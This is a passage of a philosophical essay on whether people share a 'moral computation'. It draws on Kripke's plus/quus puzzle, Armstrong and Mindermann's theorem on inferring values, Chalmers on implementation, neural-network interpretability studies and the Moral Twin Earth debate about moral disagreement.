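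Someone else pointed out that we can check multiplication independently of our calculators, but not morality. If 90% of our calculators give 1967 for 19 times 103, we can lay out 19 rows of 103 pebbles and count 1957. On a moral question, we can only consult more calculators. Another reader doubted that there is a separate moral computation. A program that lists the whole numbers by repeatedly adding one will output every prime number, but no part of it works out which numbers are prime. Moral verdicts might likewise be a few of the outputs of machinery that produces preferences in general.

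### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke had already found the same difficulty in arithmetic, and described it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic then suggests that you have forgotten what you used to mean by "plus". You meant "quus", where

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

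All the sums you have done fit quus as well as they fit plus, so the sceptic suggests that you should say 5 if you want to go on as before. The suggestion is absurd, but Kripke asked what fact about you makes it false. Your past answers don't make it false. A rule you once learned, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, doesn't either, because the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

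The natural reply is that you were disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. Extensional equivalence depends on dispositions too, since it compares what two judges would say. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite, because some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. His more serious objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 38 + 45 is 73. If people's dispositions determine what they mean, this person is computing a function slightly different from addition and never makes a mistake.

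It is hard to exclude mistakes by asking what people would say in ideal conditions, with unlimited attention, time and memory, because nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would say about anything. If we instead define ideal conditions as those in which the person gives the correct sum, we assume that the person was adding, which is the point in dispute.

Kripke concluded that no fact about you alone determines which computation you are carrying out, a view he attributed to Ludwig Wittgenstein. On this view, we say that people are adding when their answers agree well enough with everyone else's. This allows for mistakes in arithmetic, but it works badly for morality, because the first person to condemn slavery in a society that approved of it would count as making a mistake.

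Many philosophers think that Kripke gave up too soon. David Lewis, for example, held that addition is a more natural function than quus, which changes arbitrarily at 57, and that we should attribute the more natural function. This is a good answer to the sceptic, but it is less useful when both candidates are natural, as Ada's and Cal's rules are.

### Condemning a harmless act

In a story from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's research, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. Suppose nobody else ever finds out. Bob says the family did wrong. He first mentions disease, then accepts that the meat was safe, but still says eating it was wrong.

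We can describe this in two ways. Perhaps Bob's moral computation condemns only acts that harm someone, and disgust interfered with it as the cosmic ray interfered with the calculator, so his verdict is a performance error. Or perhaps his computation also condemns degrading acts and uses disgust to detect them, in which case it worked correctly. Bob's verdict, his disgust and his neural activity are the same on both descriptions.

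It helps to ask Bob again when the disgust has worn off. If he withdraws the verdict, that is some evidence that the disgust interfered. But people also withdraw verdicts because they are tired of arguing, and the order in which Bob hears the arguments may affect which verdicts he keeps. If he stands by the verdict, someone who thinks morality is about harm can reply that his error is persistent.

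Some performance errors are much easier to identify. When Ben misreads a 2 as a 5, the same weakness would make him misread his shopping list, and he corrects himself as soon as he looks again. If a disturbance affects arithmetic and spelling as much as moral judgement, and people disown its effects once they notice them, we have little reason to count it as part of anyone's morality. Tiredness, drunkenness and lapses of attention nearly always meet both conditions. Disgust at the family doesn't clearly meet either, since it has little effect on Bob's arithmetic and he may be content to be guided by it.

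The disputed cases in moral psychology tend to resemble disgust more than misreading. Even if Greene is right that emotion leads people to forbid pushing the stranger off the footbridge, the emotion could be disrupting a utilitarian computation or could be part of a different one, and measuring how quickly it acts won't settle which.

### One set of verdicts, many sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They were interested in machines that are supposed to learn what people want by watching what they do. They represent a person by two things:

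- a reward function R, which gives a score to each action in each situation and stands for what the person values;
- a planner p, which turns values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

The person's policy, π, is what they would do in every possible situation. A planner p and a reward function R fit the person if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows all of π, so no further observation could help. Even then, every reward function fits if we pair it with a planner that produces π from any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

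Suppose, for example, that we know all 50 of Ada's verdicts and want to know what she values. Each row of the table predicts all 50 verdicts.

| Ada's supposed values | How she turns them into verdicts | Verdicts that go against her values |
|---|---|---|
| Save more people than you harm, and never use harm as a means | She gives the verdict that fits her values best | 0 |
| The exact opposite | She gives the verdict that fits her values worst | 50 |
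| None | She gives these 50 verdicts whatever she values | 0 |
| Save more people than you harm | She gives the verdict that fits best, except that she recoils and forbids the act if the harm is a means | 10 |

The last row gives Ada the same values as Cal. If it is correct, they share a moral computation, and she makes a performance error in the ten cases where they disagree. Many other rows are possible, since there are 2^50 (about 1.1 quadrillion) ways to assign "permit" or "forbid" to the 50 cases, and Ada could be aiming at any of them if we attribute the right mistakes to her. More cases would have helped with the drug committee's record, but here we have already seen every case and still not excluded any set of values.

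Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that describes them, and argue that the simplest pair is not the right one. Part of the argument takes only a line. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the values it receives and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

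−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

If certain values can explain a person's behaviour, the opposite values can explain it too, provided the person always chooses what serves those values least. The second explanation is hardly any longer than the first, because it only adds two minus signs, one to the values and one to how the person pursues them.

Descriptions like the third row of the table are a further problem because they are almost as short as any that fits. A short instruction produces π from any pair that fits, and another turns π into "values nothing and does this anyway". A believable account of a human being would have to be longer, because it must specify the strength of every bias. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann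 argue that a believable account must be longer but don't prove it, and their results assume a programming language that isn't rigged in favour of one answer. Counting the program's running time as well as its length makes no difference.

We also can't use simplicity to choose between the first and last rows of Ada's table. Both descriptions contain a test for numbers and a test for means. The first lists both tests among her values, while the last lists the test for means among her mistakes. Moving that test doesn't change the description's length, but it determines whether Ada's refusal to use people is a moral conviction or a bias.

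People judge each other's values and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hold that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. Yudkowsky relied on the psychological unity of humankind for his claim that people have similar moral computations. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, that unity also lets people interpret one another.

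But the shared assumptions have limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This also makes it risky to settle the matter by asking people which of their own judgements were mistakes.

A more promising reply is to look inside people's heads. The theorem is about behaviour, and two people who behave alike may be thinking differently. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which opposite goals lead to the same move. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which he can beat only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want to win and be relying on the odds, or she may want to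 flatter Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confidence.

If we could read Alice's program, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she stays in when her chances are good or when they are bad. This works only if the parts of the program mean what their labels suggest. A brain has no labels, so we would first have to find out what each part represents. In Ada's case, we might find two tests, one after the other, and still not know whether the second is a value or a mistake.

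### Rocks and walls

Looking inside also assumes that there is a fact about what a physical thing computes. On a very simple account, a system performs a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that the two go through matching sequences. Schweizer lists Kripke, Hilary Putnam and John Searle among the philosophers who have set out this account. Putnam argued in 1988 that the account makes nearly everything a computer.

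*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains the argument and replies to it. Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can call its condition during the first minute s1, during the second s2, and so on up to s7. We can then compare it with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. If "A" means being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "B" means being in s2, s4 or s6, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine does. The same relabelling works for any other machine of this kind. Searle similarly claimed that we could see his wall as running the word processor WordStar.

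If this were enough, a rock could share Ada's morality. We could pair seven of its states with her verdicts on seven cases, and the rock would count as giving the same verdicts.

Chalmers answers that a computation includes what would have happened as well as what did. If the fourth case had been different, Ada might have given a different verdict, but the rock would have done the same thing. A system implements a machine only if it would go to the correct next state from every state the machine could be in, including those it never enters.

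This condition is weaker than it looks. Chalmers shows that a rock can meet it for any machine that receives no input, as long as the rock contains a clock and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it. For machines that do receive input, adding a memory that records every input is enough. A system with a dial and such a memory implements every machine that gives the same outputs as it does. For example, one machine might output zero whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero in either case. If we give the first machine a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as implementing the second. By the same reasoning, Dot would implement Ada's procedure if she carried a dial and kept a record of her cases.

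Chalmers therefore adds that when a computation's states have several components, as in most interesting computations, each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The regions must also affect one another as the computation specifies, for every combination of their states. To implement Ada's procedure, a brain would need one region that registers the result of counting and another that registers whether the harm is a means. Dot's diary doesn't provide these regions. A cheat is still possible in principle if every region records the entire previous state of the system. But with three regions, the system would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large.

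According to *Computation in Context* (2024), few philosophers now accept that everything computes everything, and most avoid this conclusion by restricting which pairings of physical and computational states count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a recent restriction proposed by Anderson and Piccinini. Suppose we label the rising temperatures of a rock in the sun 0, 1, 0, 1. We can work out how far through the sequence the rock is from its exact temperature, but not from the label 0 alone. They argue that in a genuine computation, the physical state should be no more informative about what comes next than the label is.

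Some critics, including Bishop in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, object to Chalmers's use of what would have happened. Their debate is about consciousness, and it does seem odd that a brain connection that is never used could affect someone's experience. The objection matters less for morality, because a large part of what we want to know about Ada is what she would say about other cases.

Chalmers's reply to Putnam, even if it succeeds, doesn't answer Chappell's question. Chalmers accepts that a brain carries out many computations at once, and that our purposes may determine which of them we mention. He insists only that each description is objectively accurate or inaccurate. Chappell wanted to know which of the accurate descriptions is Bob's morality.

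If a computation is just the causal structure of a process, an accurate description of it also includes the mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this account, a computer that malfunctions while computing one function is successfully computing another. Similarly, if disgust makes Bob condemn the family, his brain implements a computation in which disgust leads to condemnation, so his condemnation can't count as a performance error, and neither can any other judgment.

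Philosophers who favour the mechanistic account hold that the parts of a computing system have functions, and that the system miscomputes when a part fails to perform its function. This works well for calculators, whose parts got their functions from a designer, but it is harder to apply to people. In the 2008 discussion, a reader remarked that only natural selection "designed" human beings, and only to copy their genes. If that determines the function of moral judgement, then a correct verdict is the kind that helped our ancestors to have descendants. Few people would accept that this is what they mean by "right". Armstrong and Mindermann also reject the idea that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

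### What the outputs mean

A brain's outputs need interpreting too. The philosopher William MacAskill made this point against functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. Under the theory, people should choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure everywhere it runs, for instance in the mind of someone simulating them. The theory therefore depends on there being a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm.

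MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no objective fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign where the ordinary one shows none, and none where the ordinary one shows a minus sign. Asked for 2 + 3, it shows −5. If the minus sign means what it means to us, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then changes its sign. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators do the same thing in different notation. MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes, and that whether their algorithms match depends on how we read the symbols.

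We can imagine a foreign judge of the same kind who says "forbidden" whenever Ada says "permitted", and vice versa. He may have the opposite morality, or he may just use the words the other way round. In practice, we could easily find out which. If he readily does things he calls "forbidden" and blames people for things he calls "permitted", he agrees with Ada. The meaning of his words depends on the role they play in his life, as Jackson and Pettit's moral functionalism would lead us to expect. The calculator puzzle seems hard because MacAskill describes the display but not what the people in that country do with the answers.

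This reply assumes that the judge mostly acts on his moral views. A critic could say that he has the opposite morality and consistently acts against it. This is the same possibility as in the second row of Ada's table, and we can rule it out only by making a normative assumption.

The same question arises for a single electronic component. An AND-gate outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* (2019) notes that we can also use it to compute "or". If a high voltage stands for "false", the gate outputs "false" only when both inputs are false, as "or" does. In Ada's case, this relabelling is harmless, because "permit if the act passes both tests" and "forbid if it fails either" are the same rule.

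*On two different kinds of computational indeterminacy* distinguishes relabelling from the choice of which physical states to group together, which we have to make before we can interpret a system's states. In an example from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, a device works with low, medium and high voltages. It gives a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if both are low, and a medium voltage otherwise. The device computes "or" if we group medium with high, but "and" if we group medium with low. Similarly, if a moral judge can approve, hesitate or condemn, we must decide whether to count hesitation as a kind of permission.

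Frances Egan holds that a device's causal organisation, not what its states represent, determines its computational identity (*Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*). We can apply this view to the judge by recording all three responses. We then avoid the choice, but we also give up the simple question of what he permits.

### Writing the assumptions down

If we can't avoid making assumptions, we can at least state them. June Ku has tried to state them precisely enough to write them as computer code. Ku's program takes a complete causal model of a brain, attributes a decision algorithm to it, and then works out the person's values. Nobody could run the program, because it would need unlimited computing power. But Ku invited readers to point to any function in the code that we don't know how to compute.

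The program takes into account how the brain would respond to every possible input. Ku looks for an explanation that is coherent, parsimonious, isomorphic to the brain (its structure matches the brain's) and instrumentally rational (it has the person choosing sensible means to their ends). To derive values from this explanation, the program takes into account how the person might develop and combines the values they could come to hold. It gives more weight to values that better satisfy the person's own standards for making decisions, and is designed to avoid introducing unrelated distortions.

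The requirement of instrumental rationality rules out the reading on which Ada always does the opposite of what she values. It also favours the reading on which she never makes a mistake over the one on which she has Cal's values and recoils. Taken alone, that preference would turn every regular bias into a value, so a man who is always harsher towards people with foreign accents would count as valuing that harshness. The last stage can correct this. If the man's own standards condemn prejudice, his values will move away from it. Similarly, Ada's values will move towards Cal's if she thinks, on reflection, that her recoil deserves no weight.

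This seems a sensible way to treat the case of Bob and the family that ate its dog. Disgust would belong to Bob's morality only if his own standards, applied consistently, supported relying on it. The method also fits Yudkowsky's view that a moral question includes the rules for changing it.

The criteria can conflict, however. A simple explanation might attribute several mistakes to Bob, while a more complicated one might attribute none. Someone has to decide how to weigh simplicity against rationality, and different reasonable weightings could give Bob different values. Ku's code makes such decisions explicit so that people can criticise them, but the decisions don't come from facts about Bob's brain.

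### Testing a procedure by interfering with it

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face the same question, but they can change any part of a network and see what happens. One method is to propose an algorithm and test whether the network's parts behave as the algorithm's parts would. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory behind this method as a way to avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's internal workings.

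If we could interfere with Ada's brain, the test would go like this:

1. Suppose we suspect that a certain region registers whether the harm is a means. We give Ada a case in which an act saves five people and harms one as a side effect, and record the state of the region.
2. We give her the same case with the harm as a means. Normally she forbids the act.
3. We repeat the second case but force the region into the state we recorded.
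4. If we are right about the region, Ada will now permit the act.

If her verdict matches the proposed algorithm's prediction for every such exchange, we have good evidence that she uses that algorithm. This test is a much more precise version of Evans's suggestion to look at which abilities people lose together.

In a neural network, a single quantity may be spread over many artificial neurons. Researchers therefore use a translation, called an alignment map, between the network's internal states and the variables of the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow any translation, however complicated. They proved that we can then match any network to any algorithm for the task, under five conditions:

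- the possible inputs can be put in a list, even if it is infinite;
- different inputs always produce different states in each layer of the network;
- every output is reachable from each layer;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the parts of the algorithm;
- the network gives the right answers.

The second condition matters most. If each input produces a distinct internal state in the network, that state identifies the case, and we can use a complicated enough translation to recover whatever the algorithm would have calculated. Chalmers's memory for inputs identifies the case in much the same way. This kind of translation would also let us find Ada's two tests in Dot's table. We could sort the rows by the test results each case would get, and describe a move from one group of rows to another as a change in a test result.

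Sutter and colleagues found such translations in experiments with language models. The task was to identify who receives something when one person gives it to another. If Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it away, the correct answer is Juana. With complicated translations, the researchers matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to models with random settings. These models had learned nothing and couldn't do the task, so the match evidently came from the translation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find a suitable translation from limited data, but in the experiments, the translations also worked on examples the researchers had kept back for testing.

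The problem goes away if we allow only linear translations, which in these experiments did little more than rotate the network's states. But that assumes that networks store information in a form that rotation can reveal, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues say that without this assumption, there is no principled way to decide how complicated a translation to allow. This is a more technical version of Chappell's question about how to abstract a brain.

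More encouragingly, they found that simpler translations became good enough as a model learned the task. An untrained model with 410 million adjustable settings needed an elaborate translation, but once it was fully trained, a linear one came close to a perfect match. So although some translation always exists, the simplest one that works seems to reflect whether a network has learned a procedure. This suggests treating "carries out this algorithm" as a matter of degree. Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks, for instance, might match the same abstract algorithm to different degrees.

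### Comparing procedures without describing them

To find out whether Bob and Sally share a procedure, we may not need to know what it is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for neural networks that relies on this idea. They treat two descriptions of a procedure as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. Their method approximates this as follows:

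1. Make variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task. The variants should still use the original procedure.
2. Check whether the first network's internal states are more like those of its own variant or those of the second network. "Like" means that a linear transformation turns one set of states into the other with little error.
3. Do the same for the second network, and repeat with many variants.

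The networks score close to 1 if each resembles the other about as often as it resembles its own variants, which should happen if they use the same procedure. They score 0 if each always resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose procedures they had written by hand and therefore knew. Each network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures sorted the list and checked the result, while two counted the numbers to look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva compared 100 variants of each procedure, and networks that shared a procedure scored high. Different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 against one another, while sorting procedures averaged 0.01 against counting ones, so the method detected broad similarities as well as exact matches.

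Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had concluded that the two families do the task differently. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but only 0.13 between them. A few individual pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not establish why.

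This method improves on guessing an algorithm and looking for a translation that fits, because an investigator who has never thought of sorting can still discover that two networks do the same thing. But it requires a way to identify which parts of a network matter to the task, and it again assumes that linear comparisons are the right ones. It also can't yet be applied to Bob's brain, because nobody can make a hundred harmless variants of it.

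The method also doesn't remove the need to choose a level of description. Sun and Toneva found that their definition of equivalence gave absurd results if they tried to define an algorithm without fixing a level of detail. They therefore compare "interpretations", procedures described at a chosen level. Whether Ada and Ben have the same interpretation still depends on whether that level records the order of their tests.

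## Must two people share a computation in order to disagree?

Yudkowsky wanted Bob and Sally to share a moral computation so that their argument about abortion would be a real disagreement. We can therefore judge each test for whether two people share a computation by how well it separates real disagreements from cases where people talk past each other.

### Two true statements

Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* answers Chappell's objection to his account of what makes a moral statement true. On that account, Bob's statement that abortion is wrong is true if his own moral computation condemns abortion. Suppose Bob's computation condemns abortion and Sally's permits it, even after both have learned every relevant fact and corrected every mistake. Then Bob's statement that abortion is wrong and Sally's statement that it isn't are both true. They contradict each other no more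 than two people who say "I'm hungry" and "I'm not hungry". But Bob and Sally do seem to disagree, so Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky had analysed something other than morality.

Yudkowsky first took this to mean that Bob can't be wrong about his own morality, and much of his reply explains how Bob can. Chappell answered in the comments that he had only assumed Bob was right about it for this example. He thought Bob and Sally could disagree even if no argument would ever move either of them, and called denying this a "hefty bullet to bite". In his view, people who argue about morality are aiming at standards that all fully reasonable agents would share. Bob and Sally can therefore be talking about the same thing without sharing a computation, because both can aim at those standards even if nothing would ever persuade Bob to accept them.

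Yudkowsky had already accepted the consequence that Chappell found so implausible. He wrote that if the two computations really differ in this way, Bob and Sally are "mutually mistaken" in believing that they mean the same thing by "right", and so they are also wrong to think that they disagree. He compares them to a machine that maximises paperclips and another that maximises pencils, which do different things without disagreeing about anything. He doesn't think that stripping "should" of every particular standard would leave anything for the two machines to disagree about. But he advises against saying that other people differ in this way, since it is an extreme thing to say of anyone, and he would reserve it for paperclip maximisers.

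This advice makes the awkward result rare, but the result is just as awkward when it occurs. Bob and Sally are unlike people who only seem to disagree because they use a word differently. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow (2024) imagine Sonya, who is horrified to hear Kano, a visitor from another world, say that it's fine to torture puppies for fun. The argument ends when she discovers that "torture" means "play with" in his language. If Bob and Sally discovered that their computations differ, they would still want opposite laws on abortion, and would probably go on arguing.

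Some people do give up at that point. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay, whose highest goal was his own happiness, reported long moral conversations that ended when both sides decided their premises were too far apart. Wanting opposite laws may also be only a conflict of interests, like two people wanting the same pie. And Yudkowsky is right that apparent disagreement needs explaining and doesn't prove anything by itself.

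### Moral Twin Earth

Philosophers had already argued about a similar case involving whole societies, adapted from Hilary Putnam's 1975 story about a planet called Twin Earth. The lakes there contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Putnam held that "water" means something different on Twin Earth because it refers to a different substance. If a visitor from Earth says "this isn't water" and a local says "this is water", both are right.

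Some philosophers who think moral facts are part of the natural world treat moral words in the same way. Richard Boyd proposed that a word such as "good" refers to the natural property that regulates its use, which is roughly the property that causes people, over time, to use the word to say things that are approximately true of that property. *moral twin earth* (2011), a post on Chappell's blog, gives the example that if an act's tendency to maximise happiness regulates our practices of praise and blame, then "right" refers to maximising happiness.

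Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons replied with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons 1996) gives a later version, in which all humans, if they reflected ideally well, would settle on a moral theory based on consequences, and all Martians would settle on one based on duties. Both species use their moral words to assess people and acts, and both normally give great weight to what is "right" when deciding what to do. But different properties regulate the human and Martian words, so Boyd's theory implies that they differ in meaning, as the two words "water" do. Horgan and Timmons think this is the wrong result, because if the species met and learned each other's languages, they would translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. Horgan and Timmons call a theory chauvinistic if it ties the meaning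 of a word so closely to one group's use of it that real disagreements with outsiders disappear.

Yudkowsky's account faces the same objection, because it ties the meaning of "right" to the speaker's own computation. Horgan and Timmons think the problem could arise between two people on Earth. In 1981 Putnam described a colleague, whom Horgan and Timmons identify as Robert Nozick, who thought government spending on welfare was morally impermissible. Putnam found the colleague's belief in an absolute right to property badly supported, and the colleague considered Putnam paternalistic. Even if no amount of reflection would have brought the two moral philosophers to agree, it would be strange to tell them that they had been discussing different subjects.

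### Two planets and five tests

For a small version of this case, suppose that however long they reflected, everyone on one planet would judge as Cal does and everyone on another would judge as Ada does. Cal's people would infect the unwilling patient to save five others, and Ada's would not. Nobody has miscounted or misread anything. If the two peoples still disagree about the patient, people can disagree without being extensionally equivalent.

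The same case counts against all the stricter tests, because if disagreement doesn't require a shared function, it can't require anything that implies one. Two people who follow the same algorithm or are strongly equivalent compute the same function. Trace equivalence and bisimilarity also require matching verdicts, as long as giving a verdict counts as a visible action. Agreement on actual cases isn't a plausible requirement either, since Bob and Sally fail that test when they give different answers about abortion.

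Even Yudkowsky's own account of disagreement doesn't need the stricter tests. On his account, two people disagree when they share a computation and at least one of them gets its result wrong. When Ben misreads a 2 as a 5 and permits an act that Ada forbids, she can tell him that he is wrong, and his own rule supports her. It makes no difference that he applies the two tests in the opposite order. For this purpose a shared function is enough, provided that we compare the functions people are trying to compute and not the answers they happen to give. (If we compared the answers, extensionally equivalent people could never disagree at all.)

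Cal's people and Ada's people do respond to their verdicts in similar ways. In both societies, people avoid what they call wrong, blame others for doing it and feel guilty when they do it themselves. None of the tests covers this, because each compares only how people get from a case to a verdict.

Elliott and Isserow use another imaginary planet to show the importance of this practical role. Its inhabitants call an act "right" only if it involves a good deal of cardiovascular exercise, and think that "obligatory" acts promote fat loss. Few of us would think they disagree with us about morality. But their words differ from ours both in the acts they apply to and in the part they play in people's lives, so we can't tell from the example which difference matters more.

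A shared practical role may explain how Ada's and Cal's peoples can disagree about the patient, but it doesn't determine who is right, as Yudkowsky wanted a shared computation to do. Horgan and Timmons point out that the truisms everyone accepts about moral words fit many different theories about which acts are wrong. Ada and Cal, for example, both accept that "if an act is wrong, you ought not to do it". Horgan and Timmons think that any theory on which moral words name natural properties will probably have one of two problems. If it includes a group's detailed standards in the meaning of "right", it is chauvinistic, and if it includes only the truisms, it gives "right" no definite meaning.

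### Can we trust the impression of disagreement?

This argument depends on our impression that the two peoples disagree. Rubin (2014) discusses critics in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* who accept that there is no real disagreement, as Yudkowsky does in Bob and Sally's case. Dowell (2014) argues in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* that the impression isn't evidence about what moral words mean, even if nearly everyone has it.

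Dowell begins by noting that when we consider Putnam's planet, we use our own word and decide whether XYZ is water, whereas Moral Twin Earth requires us to decide whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as one of ours. Speaking English doesn't give us this second skill. The average child has learned about 60,000 words by the end of high school, many from a single encounter. A blind child might recognise water by taste and feel, and a sighted child who lives by the sea in another way. Either method could fail somewhere else, but both children know the word "water" well enough to communicate with it. For Dowell, whether two words have the same meaning is a theoretical question, like whether two biological processes are of the same type, and we shouldn't expect untrained impressions to answer it.

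This is a good reason not to base a theory of meaning on Martians. It has less force against Chappell, because Bob and Sally speak the same language and need no translation. Dowell's example also makes it harder to believe that people must share a computation to disagree. The two children use different methods and would give different answers about some unusual liquids, but both mean water and can disagree about whether a glass contains any. They share a subject because the same substance, outside both their heads, regulates how they use the word. If something outside Bob and Sally regulated their use of "wrong" in this way, they could share a subject while computing different functions. Yudkowsky can't explain their disagreement like this, because he thinks the moral question is inside people.

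### Disagreeing without a shared meaning

Other critics accept that the two peoples disagree but deny that this requires their words to mean the same thing. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, give an example from chemistry. One person says there is one proton in a helium nucleus, and another replies that there are two. On a familiar theory of number words, "there is one" literally means "there is at least one", so both statements are true. The speakers still disagree, because one believes there is exactly one proton and the other believes there are exactly two. Whether people disagree depends on what they accept, which may be more than their sentences literally express.

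Following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, Plunkett and Sundell hold that two people disagree only if they accept things that make incompatible demands on them. These can include plans and desires as well as beliefs. Cal's people accept a plan to infect the patient and Ada's people accept a plan to leave him alone, so their plans conflict whatever their words mean.

If every clash of plans were a disagreement, however, the paperclip machine and the pencil machine would disagree whenever they competed for the same steel. Yudkowsky says we could use "disagreement" broadly enough to cover agents with "nothing to say to each other", but he doesn't use it that way himself. Plunkett and Sundell's principle is only about what disagreement requires, so they needn't accept that every clash is a disagreement.

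Plunkett and Sundell also suggest that many disputes about values are partly disputes about which concept to use. Two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same chilli. Oscar calls it spicy, and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and there may be no fact about exactly how hot a dish must be to count as spicy. But if they agree to call it spicy, they will probably stop adding chilli powder. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people use a word in competing ways to settle how to use it. People who know all about the racehorse Secretariat's speed and victories can argue in the same way about whether he was an athlete. On this view, Bob and Sally may be negotiating over which acts to call "wrong", and the result matters because people punish and feel ashamed of what they call wrong.

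Bob would probably protest that he is arguing about abortion, not a word. Plunkett and Sundell can reply that much of the negotiation is tacit, so the people involved may not recognise it. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that these negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Even if Bob and Sally are negotiating, they have reason to care about the result only because each gives the word "wrong" an important practical role. Two people who attached no importance to the word could each keep their own definition.

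Elliott and Isserow argue that people who mean different things by "obligatory" can still contradict each other about reasons. Suppose Sonya says giving to charity is obligatory and Kano says it isn't. Even if the word means different things in their languages, Sonya will also believe that there are weighty reasons to give that have nothing to do with self-interest, and Kano will deny it. This explanation is attractive because it doesn't require Sonya to care about Kano's vocabulary. But it does require them to share the concept of a reason, and people in two different worlds might not share it. Elliott and Isserow reply that if people in two such worlds connect their concepts to the rest of life in similar ways but apply them to different acts, their theories will probably still conflict somewhere outside ethics, for instance over how people can be expected to behave.

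The conflict might not depend on anyone having a false belief. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both what is right by her own society's norms and what is "right" by the local ones. She still has to choose which norms to consult in deciding what to do. If so, Ada's people and Cal's people face the same practical question about the patient, even if their moral words mean different things.

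### A judge who is never moved

In Moral Twin Earth, the verdicts differ but play the same practical role. We can also imagine someone who shares Ada's verdicts but for whom they play no practical role. Suppose Iris applies Ada's two tests in the same order, using the same basic operations, and agrees with Ada about every possible case. If you ask her why an act is wrong, she gives Ada's reason. But her verdicts have no effect on what she does or feels. She says it would be wrong to infect the patient, then fetches the syringe because somebody has offered her money. She feels no guilt afterwards and never blames anyone else for doing the same.

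Iris passes every test, including strong equivalence, the strictest. Trace equivalence and bisimilarity can distinguish her from Ada if we count fetching a syringe as a visible action, but not if we count only what they say. The tests therefore seem too strict for Moral Twin Earth and too lenient for Iris, in both cases because they ignore what people do with their verdicts.

Philosophers call someone like Iris an amoralist, and they disagree about whether such a person makes moral judgements. Externalists, such as David Brink, think she does, and that she knows what is wrong but doesn't care. Internalists think a sincere moral judgement must have some tendency to motivate. R. M. Hare suggested that people who call an act "wrong" without being moved may be using the word as if in inverted commas, to report what others condemn. Similarly, a historian can explain what Roman law prohibited without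 feeling bound by it.

Hare's description fits Dot better than Iris, who works out new cases for herself and would correct Ada if Ada made a mistake. But working cases out correctly may not be enough either. Michael Smith compares the amoralist to a person blind from birth who uses colour words perfectly with the help of a machine that lets her feel differences between surfaces. Her accuracy doesn't settle whether she fully understands the word "red", and philosophers disagree about whether she does.

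Externalists seem to have the better account of who disagrees with whom. If Cal says infecting the patient is permissible and Iris says it isn't, they appear to disagree, even if she is willing to help him do it. Ada and Iris appear to agree about the patient, although they act in opposite ways. Ada would criticize Iris for not caring about right and wrong, not for having the wrong idea of them.

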